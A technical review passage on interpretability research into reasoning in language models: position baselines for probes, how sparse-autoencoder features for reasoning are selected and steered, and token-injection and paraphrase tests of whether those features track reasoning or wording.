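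A probe could estimate k/m without following the argument, by dividing the number of tokens so far by the usual length of a trace. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues compared six probes on Qwen3-0.6B with four simple rules based on position and either typical length or the model's previous progress report. On new traces, the probes' average errors ranged from 19.2 to 30.1 percentage points, and the rules' from 22.7 to 24.2. Three of the probes did better than all the rules, and three did worse.

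Traces longer than those used in training, which had at most 16,000 tokens, are a useful test because typical lengths no longer apply. Token 8,000 is 80% of the way through a 10,000-token trace but only 25% of the way through a 32,000-token one. On the longer traces, the best accuracy for each model was between 14% and 25%. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that position is readable, not that the models track how much reasoning remains.

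A researcher can control for position in a probe for commitment or step importance by comparing steps that occur equally far into their traces, both in tokens and as a share of the total length. They should also report the probe's score alongside that of a baseline that uses only position. Controlling for position matters most when the probe runs while the model is still writing, because the final length isn't yet known and a probe that relies on typical lengths will be least accurate on unusually long traces.

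## Selecting and steering sparse features linked to reasoning

A probe can exploit any difference between its labelled groups, including format, but a sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels. Researchers train it to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. They use labels and word lists only afterwards, to search the tens of thousands of entries for ones that seem related to reasoning.

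### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers f, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)  and  x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is one direction dᵢ, so x̂ is a constant plus the sum of all the fᵢdᵢ. A feature is one of these directions together with its activation fᵢ on each token. Training minimises

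L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds to the loss for every active feature, so the network learns to represent each activation with few of them. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the network could reduce the penalty by pairing tiny feature activations with very long directions.

The penalty also shrinks the features that remain. Suppose x contains 4 units of a direction of length 1, and λ is 2. The loss at activation f is (4 − f)² + 2f, which is lowest at f = 3, so the autoencoder understates the feature by a quarter. A Top-K autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the K largest activations for each token and setting the rest to zero. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, trained one that ended up keeping 20 of 65,536 features.

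Researchers hoped to isolate a sparse "reasoning feature" because a difference in means mixes together everything that distinguishes two groups of texts. If format, vocabulary and reasoning each had their own features, a researcher could keep the one for reasoning and ignore the others. Features are also fairly easy to inspect, since a researcher can read the passages where one is most active and list the tokens it makes more likely. But as Ma and colleagues point out, the features that researchers have interpreted so far mostly match easily recognised text, such as computer code.

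Ma and colleagues also argue that sparsity itself favours simple cues. Suppose the word "wait" contributes 4 units along one direction, while the rest of the reasoning contributes 1 unit along each of 16 others. The two parts are equally large, since √16 = 4. With a sparsity penalty of weight λ = 2, the feature for "wait" keeps an activation of 3. For each of the others, the loss is (1 − f)² + 2f, which is lowest at f = 0, so all 16 disappear. Ma and colleagues prove a version of this in which the rest of the reasoning varies at random, and a similar result for Top-K. They present it as a simplified model. A real autoencoder learns its own directions, and could learn one for any part of reasoning that recurs often enough. The argument therefore gives reason to doubt a selected feature, but doesn't show what any particular feature represents.

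### Three ways to choose candidates

The most common method compares a feature's activation on reasoning text with its activation on other text. Ma and colleagues take the feature's highest activation anywhere in each text and rank the features by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations:

d = (ā₁ − ā₀) / s,  where  s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)

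Here ā₁ and s₁ are the average and standard deviation of the feature's peak values across the n₁ reasoning texts, and ā₀, s₀ and n₀ are the same for the other texts. Suppose a feature peaks at 4, 6 and 8 in three reasoning texts and at 1, 2 and 3 in three of the other texts. The averages are 6 and 2, the standard deviations are 2 and 1, and s² is (2 × 4 + 2 × 1)/4 = 2.5. So d is 4/1.58, or about 2.5. A d of 0.8 counts as a large effect. Ma and colleagues keep the 100 features with the highest d.

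The wording of the texts can affect a feature's d. If every reasoning text contains "wait" and few of the others do, a feature that responds only to that word will get a high d. One "wait" per text is enough, because d uses only the feature's highest activation in each text.

A second method starts from a list of words. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems. They looked for words that were much more frequent in the traces, removed those that are common in books, and chose ten by hand. Khamadeev and Galichin (2025), in *Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models*, give "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" as examples of such words. The score for feature i is

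ReasonScoreᵢ = qᵢHᵢ^α − rᵢ

where qᵢ is the feature's share of all feature activation near the ten words, from two tokens before to three after, and rᵢ is its share everywhere else. Hᵢ is 1 if the feature is equally active near all ten words and 0 if it is active near only one. Its exponent, α, is 0.7. For a feature that is equally active near two of the words, H is log 2/log 10, or about 0.30, which cuts the first term to 43% of its value. The score therefore penalises features for a single word, but a feature that responds to hesitant words in general would do very well.

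The remaining method selects features by the words they promote, regardless of when the features are active. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses keywords for five strategies. The keywords for backtracking are "earlier", "previous", "initial" and "back". A feature's contribution to the score of token v is dᵢ · uᵥ, where uᵥ is the vector the model uses to score that token. Fang and colleagues keep a feature if at least two of the ten tokens it promotes most are keywords for a given strategy, each with a contribution above 0.1. This left 143 of 65,536 features for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and 357 for Qwen3-8B.

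They then steer the model with each remaining feature and have GPT-4o judge whether the next 512 tokens show more of the strategy than an unsteered continuation. This second stage tests more than a keyword list can, but GPT-4o still has only the text to judge, so a feature could pass if it makes the model write that it will try another approach without trying one.

### Features found with a reasoning vocabulary

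Galichin and colleagues trained their autoencoder on layer 19 of the same distilled R1 model, using equal amounts of ordinary chat and R1's reasoning traces. About 85 of its 65,536 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction captured 84.2% of the variance in the activations. They examined the 200 features with the highest ReasonScore by hand and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

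To test these features, they steered the model by adding each feature's direction at twice the feature's highest observed activation. They tried all 46 on MATH-500, then ran the nine best and one that shortened traces on three benchmarks. For four of these ten features, the table gives accuracy under majority voting over four responses and average trace length in thousands of tokens.

| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
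|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3%, 12.4 | 93.2%, 3.9 | 50.0%, 7.9 |
| 4395 | 56.7%, 14.7 | 95.4%, 4.1 | 52.0%, 8.5 |
| 16778 | 56.7%, 14.1 | 94.0%, 4.7 | 51.0%, 9.0 |
| 61104 | 66.7%, 12.0 | 95.0%, 3.6 | 53.0%, 7.5 |
| 3942 | 56.7%, 11.1 | 93.0%, 3.4 | 46.5%, 6.7 |

The 2.2% accuracy gain and 20.5% increase in trace length reported in the abstract come from steering different features. Steering feature 4395 raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.2 points with traces only 5% longer. Steering feature 16778 made traces 20.5% longer but raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. The largest gain on AIME came from feature 61104, which made traces slightly shorter on all three benchmarks, so extra length can't explain every gain.

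Chance could explain some of these gains. The 2.2-point gain on MATH-500 is 11 problems out of 500, and the 13.4-point gain on AIME is four problems out of 30. Galichin and colleagues also chose the features based on their MATH-500 results, so the chosen features' scores on that benchmark are probably too high. The main results don't include a comparison with random features steered at the same strength.

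Galichin and colleagues then looked for the features in Llama-3.1-8B, a base model not trained for long reasoning. They trained an autoencoder on the base model and ordinary text, then continued its training with the reasoning model, reasoning text, or both. They counted a feature as present if its cosine similarity with some direction in the new dictionary was at least 0.7.

| Model and text used to train the autoencoder | Share of the 46 features present |
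|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning text | 4% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning text | 51–60%, depending on the order of training |

This is better evidence than the steering results that the features do more than detect words in the input. The base model processed the same traces, including every "wait", so a feature that merely responded to the word should have appeared there too. But a feature that prepares the model to write "wait" would also be missing from the base model, which had not learned to write the word so often. The method also missed 40% to 49% of the 46 features even with the reasoning model and reasoning text, which resemble the original conditions. Training can also rotate a direction, as Nabi found for the difference in means, and a rotated feature would count as absent.

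### Steering towards a strategy

Fang and colleagues tried to steer models towards a particular strategy, such as backtracking or checking an answer by another method. Three language models voted on whether the steered text showed more of the strategy. Averaged over two models and five strategies, steering with sparse features succeeded in 76% of cases on AIME problems and 87% on GPQA questions. Steering with a direction calculated from labelled examples succeeded in 62% and 72%, and directly raising the scores of the keywords succeeded in 41% and 49%.

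Fang and colleagues conclude from the last comparison that the features do more than promote keywords. In one example, boosting keywords made the model write "another" while it kept testing values, whereas steering made it look for another approach. But they trained their main autoencoders on the last layer. If they also add the direction to that layer's output, as their formulas imply, no attention or perceptron module follows. Apart from a final rescaling, steering then only shifts each possible next token's score by an amount fixed for that token. This is still a form of word boosting, applied to the whole vocabulary instead of four or five keywords. The result shows that choosing words differently can change a model's strategy, but not that the feature represents that strategy.

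Steering in earlier layers could do more, because later layers would process the changed activation. Fang and colleagues report strong control in Qwen3-8B when steering at most of the layers they tried after layer 20 of 36. They did not compare steering at those layers with boosting across the whole vocabulary.

They also tried to correct wrong answers. After a flawed trace, they inserted "wait" to make the model continue and steered it with a feature chosen by a separate trained network. The distilled R1 model corrected 33% of its wrong MATH-500 answers with steering and 21% with "wait" alone. Across both models and three benchmarks, steering's average advantage was 7 percentage points. They describe this in the abstract as an improvement in accuracy, but every case started from a wrong answer, so the experiment could not measure how many right answers steering would spoil. Some of the advantage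 may also come from the network that chose the feature.

A small test of the opposite intervention subtracted the feature for checking by another method while the distilled R1 model solved AIME 2024 problems. Such checks fell from 13 to 9 per response, and traces became 14% shorter. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

### Starting a chain of thought

Galichin, Fang and their colleagues steered models that were already writing out their reasoning. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead tried to start a chain of thought in models instructed to answer directly.

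They gave each model 1,000 GSM8K training questions with two instructions, to answer without explanation or to think step by step. They compared average feature activations just before the model wrote its first token and selected the features with the largest differences. They then steered with each feature on training questions and kept those that consistently helped. Wording can affect this selection because the instructions differ and because a step-by-step solution and a bare answer usually begin with different words.

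The main experiment used steering only at the first token, with one feature for each Llama model, five for each Qwen model and ten for each Gemma model. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on one logical deduction task from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH).

| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, direct and steered | GSM8K, step by step | BBH, direct | BBH, direct and steered | BBH, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
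| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 50.8 | 61.6 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 39.6 | 66.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 83.2 | 88.4 | 98.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 86.4 | 95.6 | 95.2 |

The gains on GSM8K are far too large to be due to chance. Steering also made the answers longer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 17 tokens to 83, compared with 234 when the model was instructed to work step by step. The models were writing out short solutions, which is enough to explain the gains.

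On GPQA-Diamond, steering mostly made little difference or reduced accuracy. The step-by-step instruction lowered accuracy too, so He and colleagues suggest that these questions depend less on multi-step reasoning. A length limit is a more likely explanation. Both Qwen models' step-by-step responses averaged about 510 tokens with very little variation, so most were probably cut off before giving an answer. In a separate test on a distilled R1 model, which wrote more than 3,500 tokens per question, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 42.9% with written reasoning and to 41.4% with steering.

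As a control, He and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with random features. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 26.1%, close to the 24.5% it had without steering, so the effect depends on the choice of feature. Steering with the difference in means between the two instructions raised accuracy to 68.4% in this model, nearly as high as with the sparse feature, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-4B. They also told the model to restate the problem with words such as "First" and "Therefore", without calculating anything. The feature was less active under this instruction than under the direct one. This rules out the possibility that the feature simply tracks a request for step-like formatting, but it could still prepare the model to begin a worked solution.

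The feature that steers the model so well is a poor detector of reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B, its highest activation over the first 20 tokens averaged 0.10 under the step-by-step instruction and 0.01 under the direct one, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.13. That gives a Cohen's d of about 0.3, a small effect. The activation also did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. He and colleagues regard the feature as a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode, not as a measure of how well it reasons, but it would still miss most cases in which the model is in that mode.

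### Suppressing features during reasoning

If a feature contributes to reasoning, suppressing it should make the model's answers worse. He and colleagues suppressed 25 candidate features in Qwen3-4B while it followed the step-by-step instruction. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on the BBH task. The responses stayed about as long, so length alone was not enough for a correct answer. But suppressing 25 features at every token may damage the model in other ways, and the researchers report no comparison with 25 other features of similar strength.

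Cheng and colleagues give an example of such damage. They studied layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, both in its normal thinking mode and in a mode that leaves the reasoning section empty. They chose the three features with the highest total activation in thinking mode and suppressed each one while the model was reasoning. One of them, feature 4416, was most active on phrases such as "let's see" and on intermediate calculations, so they describe it as a monitor of the reasoning. The table gives the changes from normal, with markers and LaTeX (the code for typeset mathematics) counted per 1,000 tokens.

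| Feature suppressed | Markers such as "wait" | LaTeX | Length | Responses that kept a boxed final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +34.2 | −40.3 | +454% | 0% |
| 4416 | −19.4 | −35.2 | +410% | 10% |
| 8893 | −4.3 | −29.5 | +107% | 0% |

Cheng and colleagues infer that the same features support both reasoning and mathematical formatting. A simpler explanation is that the model kept repeating itself and never reached the end of the solution, where the boxed answer goes. The share of distinct words also fell by 37% to 63%, though that share falls in any text as it gets longer. Because Cheng and colleagues chose the features for their total activation, they may have picked ones the model needs for any kind of writing. They did not measure accuracy.

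Suppressing feature 28634 made traces more than five times as long and filled them with markers, but the boxed answers disappeared. An intervention can therefore make a trace look much more deliberate without helping the model reach an answer.

### What steering can prove

Steering shows that a direction influences the output, but not what the direction represents. Ma and colleagues point out that steering a feature that mainly detects "wait" could make the model write the word more often and change the text that follows, even if the feature has no part in reflection or backtracking. This could both lengthen traces and raise accuracy. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, the distilled R1 model corrected about a fifth of its wrong MATH-500 answers when the researchers did nothing more than insert "wait".

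The results from He and colleagues have a similar explanation. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first tokens on GSM8K were answers or parts of answers, such as "16" or a dollar sign. With steering, the most likely first token was "Let", which often opens a worked solution. Once the model has written "Let", it may continue with a worked solution as it ordinarily would. As this explanation predicts, steering with this single feature lost most of its effect when He and colleagues applied it after the first token.

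An experimenter could test this by starting the response with "Let" without changing the activations. If accuracy rose from 24.5% to about 73%, the change in first word would be enough to explain the feature's effect. A much smaller rise would mean that the feature has some further effect. For "wait", an experimenter could raise the word's score directly until the model writes it as often as it does under steering, then compare accuracy between traces of similar length. Fang and colleagues' comparison with keyword boosting is the closest to this test, but they did not match how often the words appeared.

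The experimenter can also block the words while steering. If the gain disappears, the words were probably responsible for it. A gain that survives is weaker evidence that the words were not responsible, because a model can express the same doubt in other words, as Yu and colleagues found when they blocked reasoning markers.

The clearest test would compare the model's answers to the same text with and without steering. The model would read a solution to the problem about Janet's ducks that contains the planted error "16 − 7 = 10", then have to answer immediately. If the steered feature is involved in checking, steering should shift the balance from 20, the answer that follows from the error, towards 18, the correct answer, and by more than steering random features at the same strength does. The balance should not change if the feature only makes "wait" more likely. Because the model writes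 nothing between reading the error and answering, extra words or a longer trace could not cause such a shift.

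## Testing whether a sparse feature follows reasoning or wording

The steering experiments do not show what makes a feature active. Testing that requires changing the text the model reads. Ma and colleagues tested candidate reasoning features from six open-weight models in two ways. They inserted words that activate a feature into ordinary text, and they had a language model reword reasoning text without changing its meaning. Neither change should much affect a feature that follows reasoning, but if the feature follows wording, inserting the words should activate it and rewording the text should deactivate it.

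### Three criteria

Ma and colleagues call something a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- Specificity: the feature is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, in many subjects, and much less active on other text.
- No spurious correlation: it stays inactive on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- Semantic invariance: its activation stays about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

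By reasoning they mean processes such as logical deduction, counterfactual reasoning and deliberative planning.

The definition is deliberately strict and excludes some features that could matter. A feature active only when a model tries out a special case would be a real part of reasoning, but too narrow to meet the first criterion. Few of the candidates look general enough to meet it. For the Gemma 3 models, the researchers picked the top 100 features once with mathematics traces and once with traces on mixed subjects, and only 11 to 32 features appeared on both lists.

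### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

The earlier example with "wait" gave each part of the reasoning a fixed size. The theorem that Ma and colleagues prove lets the sizes vary at random. An activation is

h = av₁ + bg

where v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and g is random variation spread evenly over m other directions. The average squared length of g is 1, so a and b set the strengths of the two parts. The dictionary already contains all the directions, at right angles to each other, and the autoencoder only has to choose activations zᵢ that minimise

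‖h − Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The best choice moves every component towards zero by λ/2 and removes any component smaller than that. The cue keeps a − λ/2. The other components have a typical size of only b/√m, so more of them fall below the cut-off as m grows. On average, the share of the variation's squared length that survives is at most

2φ(u)/u,  where  u = λ√m / (2b)

φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u, and u is the cut-off divided by the typical size of a component. The table gives the bound for a penalty of λ = 0.2b. The last column comes from an exact expression in the proof, 2[(1 + u²)(1 − Φ(u)) − uφ(u)], where Φ(u) is the area under the bell curve to the left of u.

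| Dimensions m | u | Share retained, at most | Share retained, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 900 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

A cue as strong as all the variation combined (a = b) keeps 0.9 of its size, or 81% of its squared length, regardless of the number of dimensions. The autoencoder can therefore represent "wait" well even if it loses nearly everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next.

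For an autoencoder that keeps the K largest activations, the bound is much weaker, at (K/m)(2 ln(2m) + 2). With K = 20 and m = 900 dimensions, up to 38% of the variation could remain. With 100 dimensions, the bound is above 1 and rules nothing out. The autoencoders for Gemma 3 fit neither version exactly, because their penalty depends on the number of active features, not the size of their activations.

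The conclusion also depends on how the model represents reasoning in its activations. In contrast to Ma and colleagues, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, prove that a sparse autoencoder recovers the true directions for behaviours such as backtracking if each activation combines only a few such directions, the directions are nearly at right angles, and each one present has some minimum strength. Ma and colleagues assume many weak contributions instead. Both theorems can be correct, and only experiments on real models can show which assumption is closer to the truth.

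### Token injection

The main experiments cover Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B at three layers each, and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 at one layer. Ma and colleagues took reasoning text from s1K-1.1, which contains traces for 1,000 hard mathematics problems, and General Inquiry, with traces on subjects from science to everyday decisions. They took ordinary text from the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, books and academic writing. Pairing each of the seven layers with each reasoning collection gives 14 configurations. Three more models and two other ways of ranking features bring the total to 22.

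In each configuration, the procedure was:

1. Take 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary ones, each at most 64 tokens long, and select the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d.
2. For each feature, rank the tokens in the reasoning texts by the feature's average activation on them. Do the same for sequences of two and three tokens.
3. Insert top-ranked tokens into 500 ordinary passages, in eight ways. Some put three tokens at the start, scatter them through the passage or replace existing words with them. Others insert two pairs or one triple, or keep a token together with the words that usually precede it.
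4. Compare the feature's peak activation in these passages with its peak in 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's d, and keep the largest of the eight effects.

The size of that effect decides the feature's class. The last column adds up the 14 main configurations, which give 1,400 results.

| Class | Cohen's d after injection | Share of results |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% |
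| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

The abstract reports that 45% to 90% of the candidates respond to injected tokens. This range covers the main configurations and includes the weak class. Across all 22 configurations, the range is 43% to 96%. An earlier version of the paper, with 20 configurations, gives 59% to 94%.

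Including the weak class makes the result sound stronger than it is. If activations follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen altered passage activates the feature more than a randomly chosen unaltered one about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The tokens affect such a feature slightly but explain little of its activation. The share of features with a large effect ranges from 23% to 66% in the main configurations. In the two Gemma 2 models, only one to six features per configuration show a large effect.

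The large effects are still convincing. Picking the best of eight methods inflates d a little, but with 500 passages on each side, chance would very rarely produce even 0.2. In 8 of the 14 main configurations, injecting a few tokens had a larger average effect than the average difference between real reasoning and ordinary text. For Gemma-3-4B at layer 27, with the mathematics traces, the injection effect was 1.47 and the difference between reasoning and ordinary text was 0.89.

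In other cases, the tokens explain less of the activation. For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, injecting tokens raised the features' mean activation from 417 to 550, which Ma and colleagues describe as parity with the 558 reached on real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning. A few features with very high activations probably dominate the means.

The comparison passages were unaltered, so part of an effect could come from disrupting the text with any out-of-place words. In the configuration just described, putting the tokens at the very start worked best for 70% of features, and random words in the same position would have been a useful control. Words also carry meaning, so a feature may respond to a word because it represents what the word means. A feature that represented watermelons in any form would respond to the word "watermelon" inserted into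 an unrelated text, and a feature for inference might properly respond to "therefore". Token injection shows that a word is enough to activate a feature, but not that the feature represents only the word.

### Counterexamples from a language model

To test the features that injection did not explain, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. The steps were:

1. Gemini reads the feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that strongly activate it, with the activation on each token, and proposes what the feature detects.
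2. It writes five passages without reasoning that fit this hypothesis. A passage counts as a false positive if its peak activation exceeds half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning texts.
3. It paraphrases reasoning texts that strongly activate the feature, keeping the meaning but changing the vocabulary, syntax or style. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if its peak is below a tenth of the threshold in step 2, or 5% of the maximum.
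4. It repeats the process with a revised hypothesis, for up to ten rounds, and stops early after three false positives and three false negatives.
5. It then decides whether the feature is a genuine reasoning feature or a confound.

In the earlier version of the paper, Gemini wrote new reasoning passages for step 3, so a feature could fail because the new passage was about a different subject. Paraphrases are a fairer test because they keep the subject the same.

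Feature 4010 of Gemma-3-4B, at layer 22, evidently responds to an opening phrase. One text that activates it strongly is a calculation of how many marbles Olivia has if she starts with 7 and finds 2 more. The activation peaks on the word "I" in "First, I need to". The feature was just as active, at about 677, on a passage Gemini wrote that begins "First, I need to wipe the table" and goes on about crumbs and paper towels. If 677 is the maximum, activation above about 339 on text without reasoning counts as a false positive, and activation below about 34 on text with reasoning counts as a false negative. Activation fell below 34 on a paraphrase that starts with Olivia's 7 marbles, adds the other 2 and gets 9, although it contains the whole calculation.

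Other published examples are less clear. Feature 14872 also responds to first-person planning. In one of its supposed false positives, someone assembling a bookshelf has to work out which board goes at the bottom and decides to look for the pre-drilled holes near the edge. This is a small piece of deliberative planning, which the definition counts as reasoning. For feature 491, one original text contains a plan for approaching a question about the ethics of AI. The paraphrase omits the plan and states only that the greatest risks lie in data collection, so a feature that tracked planning should be inactive on it. Gemini wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdicts, so a mistake about what counts as reasoning could affect both.

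After injection, 364 results in the main configurations remained context-dependent. Ma and colleagues examined 248 of them, up to 20 per configuration. Gemini judged none of them genuine and classified 236 as confounds with high confidence. It also rejected all 117 features they examined in the three additional models.

Under the stopping rule, a feature can easily fail if testing runs long enough. A good feature that misses one in ten fair paraphrases has about an 89% chance of missing at least three over ten rounds of five, but only about a 7% chance over two rounds. Ma and colleagues report that 75% of the features for which they give counts finished within two rounds, so most of these features must miss far more than one paraphrase in ten. For the 31% that finished in a single round, at least three of the five paraphrases and three of the five ordinary passages were counterexamples.

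### The missing control

A failure rate of 100% is hard to interpret without knowing how often other features fail. Ma and colleagues did not run the same tests on any feature with an established meaning. If a feature for watermelons also failed, because it was active on the word "watermelon" in unrelated text and inactive on "a large green fruit with red flesh", the result would be more informative about sparse features in general than about reasoning.

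Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) provide a partial baseline in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activate it, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and measured the share of new passages on which the feature was active. In Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automated measure of interpretability. Only 82 of these (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages.

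To check whether the new passages were similar to the real examples, people rated passages without knowing where each came from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of other real examples. The failures are therefore mostly due to the features rather than to poor imitations.

Ordinary features thus usually activate on new text that resembles the text already known to activate them, so the failures that Ma and colleagues found are not simply what any sparse feature would show. But Tian and colleagues used a much easier test. GPT-4.1-mini could reuse the typical words, and a new passage about watermelons would normally contain the word "watermelon", whereas in Ma and colleagues' test Gemini tried to avoid whatever the feature seemed to detect. Tian and colleagues also counted any activation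 above zero as success. The baseline is further biased towards easy cases because it leaves out rare features and features that need long passages to become active.

Tian and colleagues also found that features in wider dictionaries fail to activate on similar text more often, on average. One cause they discuss is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may be inactive on an algebra problem because an algebra feature is active instead. A general reasoning feature could fail the paraphrase test in the same way if the new wording activated a more specific feature. But absorption cannot explain the false positives, and the Gemma dictionaries that Ma and colleagues used are fairly small, with 16,384 features each.

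The missing control would take little new work. An experimenter could choose features for concepts such as watermelons, negation or French text, run the same injections and have Gemini attack them for the same number of rounds. Features that ranked low for reasoning could serve as a second comparison. If the concept features mostly passed, the failure of every reasoning candidate would be much stronger evidence.

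### Which features had a chance to pass

How the candidates were selected limits the result as much as the tests do. The texts were at most 64 tokens long, and an appendix describes them as truncated, which suggests that each came from the start of a trace. Long traces often open by restating the problem or announcing a plan. Checking and backtracking mostly come later, so features for them may not have reached the top 100. Many of the published example features respond to openings such as "To tackle this effectively, I need to", which is consistent with this concern.

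Using ordinary texts for comparison also favors such features. A passage from the Pile rarely describes what its writer is about to do, so a feature for first-person intentions will separate the traces from the Pile passages well. Comparing the traces with diaries or instructions in the first person would remove that advantage. The Pile also contains some reasoning, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, which would lower the d of a feature that tracked reasoning in any style.

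Ranking by peak activation favours features that respond strongly to a single word. It also makes token injection more likely to succeed, because one inserted token can set the peak for the whole passage. Ranking by average activation over the passage would favour features that stay active while an argument develops.

Ma and colleagues obtained similar results when they ranked features by AUROC or by how often they were active, but both rankings used the same short texts and peak values. They limit their conclusion to single features selected by comparing activations. A model could spread information about reasoning over many features, each of which responds partly to wording and fails the test on its own. A probe that reads whole activations could still use that information. The experiments are therefore good evidence that this way of choosing features mostly finds ones that respond to wording,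 but much weaker evidence about whether a sparse autoencoder can represent reasoning at all.

### Steering in both directions

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 with the three features that had the highest d on the mathematics traces. They added each feature's direction at twice the feature's maximum activation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
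|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| 1053 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| 578 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

The abstract describes the changes as minimal, which is true only of feature 578. Steering with feature 1053 cut accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 24 points, to well below 25%. A model that merely reasoned badly should still score about 25% by guessing among the four options, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. A lower steering strength might have avoided this, but they tried only one. They also report no comparison with random directions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what the features represent, and they treat it as supplementary.

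Other researchers raised accuracy by steering with sparse features. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein made correct answers more probable by copying a small set of features from a chain-of-thought run into a run without one. These results are compatible with the failures because the features are different. Galichin, Fang, He and their colleagues all tested candidate features by steering and kept those that had the desired effect, while Ma and colleagues took the features that best separated two kinds of text. The feature that He and colleagues used to start a chain of thought separated its two conditions poorly, with a d of about 0.3, so selecting features by d would probably have missed it.

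A feature that makes the model write "Let" can raise accuracy and still fail every test of what it detects. Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' autoencoder for the distilled R1 model but selected their own 100 features from it. It is therefore still unknown how the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues chose by hand would fare under paraphrase.

### Features for whole steps

An ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes one token at a time, which may be why its features so often match words. An alternative is to learn features from whole reasoning steps. Zhang and colleagues took traces for 500 mathematics problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They split the traces into steps, kept only the activation at the line break that ends each step, and trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on these activations.

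GPT-5 then labelled each step as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or neither. Zhang and colleagues found the features most active on each kind, dropped those active on several kinds, and averaged the directions of the rest into one vector w for reflection. They changed the activation at the end of each step to

h′ = h − αw(w · h)

so that a positive α suppresses the direction and a negative one amplifies it. On AIME 2025 problems, the model normally wrote 90.5 reflection steps. The number fell to 58.6 with the strongest suppression and rose to 166.9 with the strongest amplification. The same vector worked on other subjects. On GPQA-Diamond, reflection steps went from 53.2 to 45.4 with suppression and to 62.8 with amplification.

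Wording could explain this as well. Zhang and colleagues focused on last-layer features and intervened at the line break, where the model predicts the first token of the next step. As with Fang and colleagues' last-layer features, steering may mainly promote words such as "Wait", which then lead to a reflection. Transfer to other subjects does not rule this out, because models write "Wait" in every subject. By the formula, α = 1 removes the direction entirely, but the model still wrote 73.6 reflection steps, about 81% of the usual number, so most of the reflection did not depend on this direction at the line break.

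They also searched for a combination of features that makes the model's next-token predictions more confident. Steering with it cut reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, or one problem in 30. The most common first words of steps also changed, from "Wait" and "Alternatively" to numbers and other signs of calculation. The main experiments did not use token injection or paraphrase, either of which could show whether the features respond to a reflection that begins with a different word.

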